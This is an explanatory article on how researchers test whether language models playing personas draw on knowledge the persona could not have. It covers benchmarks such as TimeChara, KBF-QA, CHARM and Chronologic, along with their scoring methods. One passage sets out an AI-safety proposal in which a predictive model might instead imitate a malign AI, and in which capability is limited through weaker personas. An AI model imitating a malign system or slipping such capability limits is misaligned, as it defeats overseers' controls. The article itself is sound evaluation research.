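# Testing whether a language model playing a persona uses knowledge the persona could not have

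## What counts as knowing too much, and what a test must show

When prompted, a large language model can answer in the voice of a nine-year-old or of a forecaster in January 2023. The model usually has far more knowledge than the person it plays, because it retains much of the written record from its training. Anyone who relies on this kind of role-play needs to know whether the extra knowledge gets into the answers.

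An early example involves the melting point of aluminium. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) used OpenAI's GPT models to re-run classic human experiments with simulated participants. In one of the original experiments, 52 people answered general-knowledge questions. In the simulated version, the prompt described a participant, such as Ms. Huang, who could not look anything up and had to make her best guess if unsure, and the model filled in her answer. Changing the title and surname gave 1,500 simulated people.

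The real people's median answer for the melting point was 240 °C, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. When a model called text-davinci-003 played the simulated people, their median answer was 660 °C, which is correct, and the middle half of their answers were identical. The table compares the human medians with those of text-davinci-003 and davinci, an older GPT-3 model without the later training that makes models more helpful and truthful.

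| Question | True value | Human median | Simulated median, davinci | Simulated median, text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 | 136 | 206 |
| Melting point of aluminium (°C) | 660 | 240 | 435 | 660 |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 | 100 | 212 |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 | 327 | 687 |
| Speed of sound in air (m/s) | 343 | 333 | 348 | 343 |

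The experiment had five more questions, for which no human answers exist. The median answer from text-davinci-003 was exactly right on all ten questions. GPT-4's was exactly right on eight, and it gave round figures for the other two, the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues named this accuracy the "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspected that the truthfulness training caused it, and the scattered answers from davinci are consistent with that, but OpenAI had not published enough about the models to settle the question.

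These models are now several generations old, so the result is best treated as historical. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) still lists hyper-accuracy among the distortions to expect from simulated users, based on earlier papers, including the one by Aher and colleagues.

Any single answer in the table is possible, since some people do know the melting point of aluminium and Ms. Huang might be one of them. The answers are implausible only when taken together, because at least half of 1,500 personas give the same correct figure. To fault a single answer, a test must define more precisely what the persona could not have known.

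### Boundaries and leaks

The *persona* is the person or character that a prompt tells the model to speak or decide as. Its *knowledge boundary* separates what the persona could know from what it could not. *Leakage* is any effect that knowledge beyond this boundary has on the persona's output.

The last definition needs care, because playing an ignorant person well takes knowledge. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulated students, gives the example of a learner who wrongly averages two speeds to get an average speed. To predict that mistake, a model has to know both the correct method and where this learner departs from it. That is a proper use of surplus knowledge, but it becomes leakage when the learner's answer includes something the learner could not have known, such as the correct method.

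A date can set the limit of what a persona could know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 and asked them to forecast events after that date. The date in such an instruction is a *pretended cutoff*. It falls before the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data end.

Perception can also limit what a character knows. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a game character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. The character hears the words but can't understand them, so it should not know about the mirror.

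Education is the least clear-cut of the boundaries. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated primary-school pupils in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*. Each pupil had a written profile of what the child has mastered and gets wrong. Real pupils have no such profile, and they learn during lessons, so the researcher has to decide the limits of the child's knowledge and whether they can change.

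It also matters whether the surplus knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, or in its prompt. The outcome of an election is in the weights. The mirror in the warehouse is in the prompt, because the game gives the model a full record of the scene, including the Spanish. A designer can remove a sentence from a prompt, and Zhang found that the leak stopped when the model received only what its character could observe. Rewording a prompt can't remove an election result from the weights, so the designer can only instruct the model to behave as if the knowledge were missing.

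*Stated leakage* appears in the text, as when a Victorian diarist mentions penicillin. *Unstated leakage* changes a choice, a rating or a forecast without appearing in the text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found unstated leakage in simulated survey respondents. Their prompts said that the respondent had never heard of an obscure product or organisation. The respondent denied knowing it, so reading the transcript would not have revealed the leakage, but still rated real items with a good record above invented ones with similar names.

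People have a milder version of the same problem, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) describes an experiment in which adults read about a girl whose violin had been moved while she was away. Those who knew where it was were less sure that she would look where she had left it (59%, against 71% for those who did not know). Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven larger experiments, reported in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (2014), and estimated the effect at less than half the original size.

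### Who depends on the boundary

Market researchers and social scientists have begun to give questionnaires to simulated respondents, which are cheap and do not get tired. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cautiously recommends them for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where a false lead does little harm. Leakage matters most when researchers want to know how people would react to something new to them. If the model already knows a product's reviews, its answers are not first impressions.

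Forecasting has a similar problem with backtests, in which a researcher scores a method on past events because waiting for future ones can take years. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest training cutoffs, which leaves few events that are both finished and unknown to the model. If a model could successfully pretend to have an earlier cutoff, researchers could test it on decades of past events. If it can't, the backtest measures the model's memory instead of its ability to forecast.

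Teachers practise on simulated pupils, and developers test tutoring systems on them. A simulated pupil that drops a misconception at the first hint makes a poor lesson look effective.

A proposal in AI safety also relies on simulated humans. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using a language model to predict the work of human researchers. They treat the model as a predictor of text and the prompt as evidence about the world the text comes from. They fear that the model will instead predict the work of another AI system, possibly a malign one, which is more likely if the prompt asks for something no human could write. One of their remedies is to ask only for what people could produce.

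A stricter version would limit the knowledge and skill a model applies to a task by having it play someone less capable, such as a programmer who knows nothing about breaking into networks. The limit would work only to the extent that the model avoids using knowledge the persona lacks.

Hubinger and colleagues encountered the boundary problem when they considered having a model predict the past. Suppose a model with training data up to 2022 is given a prompt that describes a nuclear war in 2020. The model has learned that no such war happened, and they warn that this could bias it away from the world in the prompt. Their cleaner option is to ask only about the period between the end of the training data and the building of the model. Even then, the model has access to one fact from after its training data ends, which is that somebody built it.

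### Four requirements

The scene with the mirror shows what a sound test has to contain, because Zhang's design covers all of it.

1. **A defensible boundary.** Someone has to be able to say why this persona could not know this fact. In the mirror scene a data file lists the languages the character speaks, and Spanish is missing. The aluminium question has no such line. It can show that a simulated crowd is unrealistic, and it cannot show that any one member of it knew too much.

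2. **Proof that the model holds the excluded knowledge.** A model that cannot read Spanish will keep the mirror secret without any effort, so Zhang asked each model, in a separate call, to translate the sentence. The smaller models in the aluminium experiment show what goes wrong without this step. One of them gave a median melting point of 6 °C, and a median of 6 for the number of bones in the body. Its simulated people were certainly free of hyper-accuracy. They were free of it because the model produced small numbers whatever the question, and a careless reader could have taken that for restraint.

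3. **A guessing baseline.** This is how often someone who lacks the fact would produce it anyway. Characters in games hide things in basements, so "check the basement" will sometimes be right by luck. Zhang gave every scene a counterfactual twin, a copy in which only the hidden fact is different, and counted how often replies named the twin's fact. Suppose, to make up some figures, that 30% of replies name the basement when the object is there and 25% name it when the object is somewhere else. Leakage then accounts for about 5 percentage points, and the other 25 are guesswork. Where the answer is a rating, an invented item of matching form (a fabricated twin) can do a similar job.

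4. **A permitted-use control.** A persona that answers "I don't know" to everything never leaks, and it is useless. The test therefore needs a version in which the persona may use the fact. Zhang's includes scenes where the character speaks the language or has a working translator, and there the right behaviour is to mention the mirror. The equivalent for a simulated pupil is to check that the child can still do the sums in the "mastered" part of the profile. Xu and colleagues count a failure of that sort as a fault of its own, under-competence.

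Aher and colleagues' study was not designed to test for leakage, and it meets only part of this list. Its human answers do provide a baseline for five questions, and they show how much the choice of question matters. The human median for the speed of sound was 333 metres per second, so a simulated crowd that answers 343 is only slightly out of line. For the Martian year, the human median was 365 days, apparently borrowed from Earth's year, so a simulated crowd that answers 687 is much stronger evidence of leakage.

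### Scoring forecasts and counting mistakes

A forecast made under a pretended cutoff may contain no forbidden word, and then the only thing left to examine is how good it is. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For a single question it is

B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the score for a set of questions is the average. A forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

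Suppose a persona in early 2023 would honestly give an event a 60% chance, and the event then happens. The forecast's score, its squared error, is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If knowledge of the outcome raises the forecast to 80%, the score improves to (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the persona's stated reasons may not change at all. One good score doesn't prove the model used such knowledge, since honest forecasters are sometimes confident and right, so a test has to compare averages. Li and colleagues gave models the same pretended cutoff for questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs and for questions that resolved afterwards. If the instruction worked, the two average scores should be about equal, provided the two sets of questions are equally hard.

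Testing for stated leakage requires a detector to flag replies that leak. The detector may be a person, a keyword rule, a second language model or a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations). Any detector can *miss* a real leak or raise a *false alarm* over a clean reply, and when leaks are rare, false alarms can outnumber the leaks it correctly flags.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies leak, a rate of 2%. A detector that catches 80% of leaks flags 16 of them and misses 4. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 clean replies, that adds 49 flags, so only 16 of the 65 flagged replies, about a quarter, are real leaks. Reporting the share of flagged replies as the leakage rate would give 6.5% instead of the true 2%.

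A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share of replies that use knowledge the persona could not have by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of replies flagged, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can distort the result. If the researcher had put it at 6% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give about 0.7%, roughly a third of the true figure.

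So it matters whether anyone has checked the detector against human readers, and how well it did. Zhang's rule-based scorer agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies. Xu and colleagues used four language models for the harder task of judging whether a reply fits a child's profile. When at least three of the four agreed, a manual review of about 200 replies supported the majority only 81% of the time. Errors on that scale could make a finding that 2% of replies leak unreliable, but they would have little effect on a finding that most do.

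## Asking fictional characters about events still ahead of them

A direct way to test a persona is to ask it about something it can't know yet. Novels suit this test because their events have a fixed order, so a researcher can specify exactly how far a character has got, and because large models have memorised famous novels well enough to be able to reveal later events.

*Character-LLM* (Shao et al., 2023), a paper about training models to play particular people, calls this kind of error *character hallucination*. The term covers any display of knowledge that clashes with the character's identity or period, such as Julius Caesar talking about his favourite film. Few of the paper's test questions closely tested the limits of what a character could know. Only 57 of the 1,307 asked about things beyond the character's time, and those came from a different era or story, such as asking Beethoven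 whether he can write Python code.

A model can decline the Python question by noticing that computers don't belong in Beethoven's time. It has fewer clues when a question asks a fictional character about familiar people and places, but at a point one book later in the story. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from such questions.

### How TimeChara makes a question

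The material comes from four series of novels: Harry Potter, The Lord of the Rings, Twilight and The Hunger Games. For each scene, GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of the event and a list of the characters present. Ahn and colleagues discarded summaries that were vague or described recurring events, and kept 1,643 events.

They then turned the events into questions. Some questions consist of one of 18 templates, such as "Tell me your feelings when", followed by the event's summary. GPT-4 wrote others freely from the summary, and some of these contain a deliberate mistake. They paired each question with a character and a moment in that character's story, identified by book and chapter. The chapter numbers show whether the event is still ahead of the character, and the list of participants shows whether the character was there, so the questions can be sorted into four types automatically.

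One event can yield questions of all four types. In the second Harry Potter book, Harry and Ron can't get through the barrier to their train, so they fly to school in an enchanted car. Hermione is already on the train. The table shows the resulting questions and the number of items of each type in the whole benchmark.

| Type | Items | Character and moment | Question | The reply passes if the character |
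|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 2,923 | Harry, end of first year | How did you feel when you took the car? | shows no knowledge of the journey |
| Past-absence | 1,886 | Hermione, second year | How did you feel when they took the car? | does not claim to have been there |
| Past-presence | 3,459 | Ron, second year | How did you feel when you took the car? | recalls it correctly and does not claim to have been absent |
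| Past-only | 1,379 | Harry, end of second year | Why did you take the car? | gives the right reason |
| Past-only, false premise | 1,248 | Harry, end of second year | Why did you consider swimming to school? | corrects the mistake |

Past-only questions test general knowledge of earlier events, whether or not the character took part in them. Together the items come to 10,895.

GPT-4 Turbo judges each reply against a label written for that item. First-year Harry's label rules out any awareness of the car journey and any expression that reveals it. Hermione's and Ron's labels contain the text of the scene and a note on whether the character was there. Labels for past-only items include the correct answer. The judge writes out its reasoning and gives the reply a 1 or a 0.

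### What the 2024 models did

Ahn and colleagues ran their main test on a sample of 600 items. The plain prompt named the character and the moment, and told the model not to answer with or mention anything from after that moment. The scores below are percentages. They are now a historical record, since all three models are at least two years old.

| Model and method | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only |
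|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 46.0 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o, event classified first | 94.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | 46.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, event classified first | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain prompt | 29.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, event classified first | 47.5 | 70.0 | 86.0 | 43.5 |

GPT-4o could accurately discuss scenes its character had lived through, but more than half the time it also discussed scenes the character had not yet reached.

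The improved scores come from an extra step before the role-play. In a separate call, the model identifies the book and chapter of the event in the question. A program compares that with the character's current point in the story. If the event is later, the role-play prompt includes a note that the event is in the character's future and the character should not answer the question. For past events, another call checks whether the character was present.

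GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified 83.5% of the future questions and 94.5% of the past ones, which is direct evidence that it had the information it needed to find the boundary. It did not use that information when the prompt merely stated the general rule. It needed to place the event in the story before replying, and general encouragement to think harder did very little. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised its future score from 46.5% to 48.5%. Having it criticise and revise its own replies, with an explicit penalty for future facts, raised the score to 48.0%.

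However, the program does the comparing and the added note nearly supplies the reply, so the 94.5% shouldn't be read as a measure of the model's own restraint. A model may still fail to follow the note. Given passages from the novels, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 89.5% of future questions correctly but stayed within what the character could know on only 46.0% of them. When the extra step goes wrong, it also makes a character deny being at an event they attended. That probably explains GPT-4o's drop from 90% to 83% on past-presence questions, although with 100 questions of that type, the drop could be partly chance.

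A model playing a character has the most trouble keeping out knowledge of future events when those events are close. Ahn and colleagues took 15 questions about the end of the last Harry Potter book and put them to Harry and Hermione at the start of each school year. GPT-4 Turbo passed at least 93% of the time when the events were at least a year away, but only 7 out of 15 times at the start of the final year. Distance can't fully explain the results, though. TimeChara picks the character's moment at random from all the earlier ones, so many of its ordinary future questions must also be about events years away, and GPT-4 Turbo passed only 19 of the 50 about Harry Potter. Perhaps it did better on the 15 questions in the earlier years because the end of the last book is easy to recognise as the end.

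### How good the judge is

GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and one of the models under test, so it might have made the same mistakes as the replies it was marking. The labels are meant to prevent this, and to test them, Ahn and colleagues marked 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judges both agreed with the human marks more often with the labels than when they relied on their memory of the books.

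In a second check, pairs of paid readers graded replies to 50 of the questions. They passed an average of 31.5 of GPT-4 Turbo's 50 plain-prompt replies, and the judge passed 33. With the classification step, the readers passed 40 and the judge 42. The judge seems slightly lenient, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the methods. Only 12 of the 50 were future questions, too few to estimate a precise error rate for the type that matters most here.

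Human ratings also need some care. In an earlier round, readers checked the benchmark's own model answers, and their agreement on whether an answer respected the boundary was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Ahn and colleagues found that some readers had not understood the idea, and agreement rose to 0.90 after they dropped nine of them.

The judge also rated how well each reply fitted the character's personality, on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4 Turbo got its highest personality score, 6.55, when its prompt included relevant passages from anywhere in the novels, but the same method produced its lowest score on future questions, 33.5%. With the classification step, its personality score was 6.27. Ahn and colleagues think the judge prefers characters who disclose freely. Replies like "I don't know what you mean" may also leave little room to sound like Hermione. Either way, a developer who chose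 a method by its personality score would have chosen the one that gives away the most plot.

### Adding an option to refuse

Multiple-choice questions remove most of the need to judge answers. In *Staying in Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,386 of them about eight novels and called the set KBF-QA, for knowledge boundary fidelity. Each question has four candidate answers and a fifth option in which the character declines to answer from its own knowledge. The character should pick the correct answer in the 2,442 questions where it knows the fact and decline in the other 1,944.

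Tang and colleagues count a character as knowing about events they took part in or witnessed, along with anything that is common knowledge in the world of the story or public within an organisation they belong to. In *Dracula*, Dr Seward searches for his escaped patient and finds him in the grounds of a deserted house, so he should be able to say where the man went. His friend Lucy writes in her private diary that she means to imitate Mina's diary-keeping, so Seward should decline to answer when an interviewer asks whom Lucy was imitating.

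The overall score penalises a model for doing well on one half at the expense of the other. If K is the accuracy on the n₁ questions the character can answer, and R is the accuracy on the n₂ questions it should decline, then

score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/K + n₂/R)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. (The formula as printed in the paper uses R twice, but the published scores fit this version.)

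The penalty can reverse the ranking of two systems. With only a character profile in its prompt, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 36.4% of the available facts correctly and declined 38.2% of the unavailable ones, for a score of 37.2. A stripped-down version of Tang and colleagues' own system declined 93.1% of the unavailable facts but answered only 10.8% of the available ones correctly. It would have beaten the profile prompt on a simple count of correct answers, with about 47%, but its score under the harmonic mean is 17.8.

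Retrieval, where a program searches the novel and adds relevant passages to the prompt, produced the opposite failure. Correct answers rose to 63.8%, but correct refusals fell to 10.0%. The added text helps the model recall what the character knows, but it also supplies information the character should not have. Both effects fit the TimeChara result for passages taken from anywhere in the books.

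Tang and colleagues propose ReverieMem, a memory system that retrieves only the facts marked as available to the character. It scored 73.3, with 68.1% on available facts and 81.2% on refusals. But the same scheme for marking who knows what determines both what the system may retrieve and which answers count as correct, so some of its lead comes from sharing that scheme with the answer key. The authors checked the questions themselves and list independent annotation as future work.

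Failing to refuse a question in KBF-QA doesn't always mean that a system has leaked knowledge. On the question about Lucy, an earlier system called BookWorld should have declined to answer but wrongly picked Mr Swales, which revealed no hidden fact. KBF-QA counts this as the same failure as naming the right person, which would have been much better evidence of leakage.

### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

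*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish models that can't identify what a character couldn't know from models that can but answer anyway. It uses 40 characters from five cultural regions, half of them real people. Suppose a model is playing Shakespeare. It first answers yes or no to whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. In a separate conversation, still as Shakespeare, it gets a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play, and the correct choice is "I cannot answer that question". Finally, the model answers the same question as Beth Harmon, which shows whether it has the fact.

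Another set of questions asks historical characters about modern things, such as what they do when their smartphone battery dies. The characters should decline these questions, which come up again in the section on anachronisms. The last two columns of the table give the share of cases in which the model recognised the limit of the character's knowledge but did not decline.

| Model | Recognised the boundary (%) | Declined to answer (%) | Recognised but did not decline: modern things (%) | Recognised but did not decline: people outside the character's world (%) |
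|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 18.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 45.2 | 4.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 64.4 | 6.8 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 37.5 | 41.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 41.1 | 18.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 59.5 | 18.2 | 30.1 |

In all six models, more failures came from answering after recognising that the character could not know the answer than from failing to recognise it. TimeChara found the same pattern in models two years older. Progress is limited to one type of question. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have almost stopped letting historical figures discuss smartphones, but when playing Shakespeare they still discuss Beth Harmon, the heroine of a 1983 novel.

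Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter. The smartphone question is about the character's own habits, while "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" sounds like a quiz question, so a model may answer it as one.

The failure rates also combine true answers with wrong ones. After denying that they knew the person, the models sometimes answered the question anyway. GPT-5.5 picked the true answer in 519 of about 640 such cases, and Gemini in 388 of about 410. When playing the person in question, GPT-5.5 gave the true answer again in 510 of those 519 cases and Gemini in all 388, so both models were almost certainly using stored knowledge.

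GPT-4o picked the true answer in only 60 of about 570 cases. Nearly all the rest must be false options, which look more like Shakespeare guessing. The instructions somewhat encourage guessing, since the model is told to give the answer the character would most likely give. Choosing evenly among the four options other than declining would have produced the true answer about a quarter of the time, but GPT-4o chose it only about a tenth of the time. GPT-4o may have been avoiding the right answer, which would itself require knowing it. The 18.9% in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much GPT-4o leaks.

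Order makes a large difference. When GPT-4o faced the two questions about an outsider in separate conversations, it declined the second 10.4% of the time. When it had just said "No" to the first in the same conversation, it declined 80.6% of the time. Han and colleagues are careful about this result, because the model may only be staying consistent with what it said a moment ago. (A similar gap appears when the forbidden fact is in the prompt, as the section on facts that a character cannot perceive describes.)

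Failure rates varied by the characters' region, from under 40% for Korean characters to over 55% for Spanish ones. That would make sense if models leak more about people they have more information on, but the figures vary so much between models that Han and colleagues treat the regional differences as a broad tendency.

In CHARM, the right answer to every recognition question is "No", and the right response to every question that follows is to decline, so a model with a habit of saying no would get full marks. Some of the knowledge boundaries are also doubtful. Rocky Balboa, whose first film is set in the 1970s, is listed among the characters who are supposedly from before 1900 and should know nothing of modern life.

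### What a direct question gives away

TimeChara's boundaries are easier to defend because they rest on chapter numbers. Its main weakness is that the question often supplies the fact the character shouldn't know. For example, asking first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car reveals that they took it, so a model could describe the flight in some detail without having been trained on the book. A model can answer other questions correctly only from stored knowledge, such as when a young Harry is asked who his wife is. The sample of 600 contains 100 future questions made from templates and 100 written freely, and the published scores combine the two types.

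GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt passed only 44% of the false-premise questions, which were about events that never happened, compared with 74% of past-only questions with a true premise. It often failed to notice that the question had swapped one person or object for another. A model that goes along with a false story about the past may go along with a true story about the future for the same reason, in which case the failure comes more from agreeableness than from leakage.

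Ahn and colleagues left out false-premise questions about the future, reasoning that a character can't correct a mistake about events it doesn't know. Such questions would still have been a useful baseline for guessing. If a model playing first-year Harry describes swimming to Hogwarts next year, which never happens, as readily as flying there, which does, then its willingness to answer doesn't come from knowing the later story.

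Broad refusal is a smaller problem for TimeChara than for CHARM, because a model that always professed ignorance would fail the past-presence and past-only questions. The average score can hide this failure, so the separate scores for each question type are more informative. Such a model would pass nearly all the future and past-absence questions, which make up half the sample, and would average about 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 44.2% with the plain prompt.

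All three benchmarks test for leakage with a single question about the forbidden fact, so they can detect leakage only when the model states it in its answer. In the first Harry Potter book, the villain turns out to be the timid Professor Quirrell. A model playing Harry in his first week at school could deny knowing this and pass. If Harry then avoided Quirrell's lessons and watched him at dinner, TimeChara would not detect the leak.

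## Looking for anachronisms in text written as if from the past

A researcher can ask a persona for a piece of writing and look for anachronisms, instead of asking it about a fact it should not have. A paragraph supposedly from 1913 might mention something that had not happened yet, or use a phrase nobody used at the time.

Some historians and social scientists would like to use language models to simulate the written culture of past eras, but the simulations would be worth little if they contained anachronisms. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compares three ways of producing such text: prompting a modern model, fine-tuning a modern model on period prose, and training a new model only on period prose.

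### Three ways to write like 1914

For the prompting test, GPT-4o received a paragraph from a book published between 1905 and 1914, along with the year, and had to continue it in the same style. The new model, GPT-1914, was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It has 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its training would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates.

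One of the paragraphs ended by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued it by discussing "wildlife and candid human photography". GPT-1914's continuation sounded much more like 1913 but made less sense, advising that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

Underwood and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate when a passage was published, then compared its estimates for each model's text with those for genuine period text. They measured the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.006 for GPT-1914. For GPT-4o, it was 0.310 with one example of period prose in the prompt and 0.350 with 20. The estimated dates for GPT-4o's text peaked in the twenty-first century.

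Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, closed the gap. After about 2,000 examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, slightly better than GPT-1914. Training on that scale can change how a model writes, but it is very unlikely to remove the model's knowledge of the rest of the twentieth century.

The classifier probably relied on coarse clues, so the next tests used expert readers and harder material. Underwood and colleagues picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, including an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and a passage on beri-beri, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of the question-passage pairs at a time, keeping the rest for testing.

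| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 (%) | Picked as the genuine passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.2 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0 | 30 |
| Prose from 1905–1914 | not tested | 56 |

For the first column, three experts read single answers and judged whether a writer in 1914 could have written each one. They found this difficult and often had to look things up. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but most answers passed, so some agreement was expected by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement score was 0.554, where 1 is perfect. Nobody measured how often the experts would have rejected the genuine passages, so the 80% is hard to interpret.

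The second column is more informative. New readers saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and picked the one they thought was genuine. They were right 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they could tell the difference, though not reliably. Neither test with human readers included GPT-1914.

The plausibility scores for the prompted models are probably too high. Up to 20% of the outputs contained a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which the scoring did not penalise. These disclaimers are clear cases of stated leakage, because they name the later fact to say that nobody knows it.

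### How Chronologic marks an answer

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark of 866 questions set between 1831 and 1930. Nearly all the reference answers come from 187 texts of the period, which they chose partly because the texts are obscure. When they removed names from 60 passages, the four models they tested restored none of the names, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results.

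Each question comes with a description of a writer or a publication. For example, one question is how central Thomas Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, to be answered as an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would answer it. Of the 866 questions, 359 involve filling in missing text, 273 involve writing a short passage or a line of dialogue, and 234 test knowledge and inference.

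The last group includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time. One is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, according to a 1924 radio handbook. Ferrite rods have advantages, but they did not exist until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information". The prompt includes an instruction to give that reply whenever nobody in the period could have known the answer.

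Underwood and colleagues do not report a separate score for these 62 questions, but the combined knowledge score limits what it could be. A model that never declined could score at most about 74 out of 100, and one that always declined would score about 26. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1, which allows only about nine outright failures, so it must have correctly declined most of the 62. It could respect the boundary when given instructions for doing so. It may well have relied on knowing when ferrite rods appeared, which would be a proper use of later knowledge.

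The benchmark scores longer answers on style as well as content. One score comes from a classifier that estimates when a text was written. Underwood and colleagues trained it on 66,000 passages, 2,000 from each decade between the 1700s and the 2020s. Its average error on unseen texts from 1831–1930 is 16.7 years, by a measure that also accounts for the confidence of each estimate.

With errors that large, a single estimate means little. If an answer meant for 1880 gets a date of 1907, the fault could lie with the answer or with the classifier. The program therefore compares each answer with genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the target date. It records where the answer's error falls among theirs, as a number from 0 to 1. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from genuine prose, these numbers would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score is

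date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

where W is the distance between the model's spread and an even one, and W₀ is the distance that genuine prose shows on average in a sample of the same size. W reaches 0.5 if every answer seems more modern than all the genuine passages. To take invented figures, if W₀ is 0.02 and W is 0.08, the score is 100 × (1 − 0.06 / 0.48) = 87.5. A model whose answers all fell exactly in the middle would score only about 50, because real writers vary.

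A second classifier distinguishes genuine period text from machine imitations. It correctly classified 88.1% of held-out passages. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving its scores much weight, because a little fine-tuning can raise them a lot.

To determine the content mark for 520 of the simpler questions, a language model judge compares the new answer with a period answer, without labels. The new answer passes if it wins or ties. The judge accepted known wrong answers 2.7% of the time and rejected good ones an estimated 4.2% of the time.

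The other 346 questions allow partial credit. The judge first compares the reference answers with one another, including the deliberately wrong ones. A Bradley–Terry model then gives each a strength θ, in much the same way that chess players get ratings from their results. Answer *i* beats answer *j* with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

The judge then compares the new answer with every reference answer, which places it on the same scale. A final step converts its position into a score out of 100, set so that the average genuine answer gets 90. Six human readers ranked 90 pairs of answers and agreed with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

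One of these questions asks whether a US Army engineer in 1861 would expect rifled guns to replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. GPT-4o wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and scored 16. The judge gives no reasons, but Underwood and colleagues suspect that this phrase broke a rule against knowing too much about the future. The rule is difficult to apply, since the real engineer, J. G. Barnard, also wrote that rifled guns were "destined to play an important part hereafter".

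### A model that knows the future can sound more like the past

The most useful comparison in Chronologic is between models with knowledge of the later twentieth century and Talkie-1930, which largely lacks it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930 as a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. It has a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which can hold a conversation.

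In the table, a positive error in years means that the text seemed too modern. The other columns run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Date fidelity | Error (years) | Passes as human text | Writing in context | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 | 71.4 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| Talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
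| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 | 60.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 68.9 |
| Talkie-1930, base | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 | 26.0 | 65.0 |

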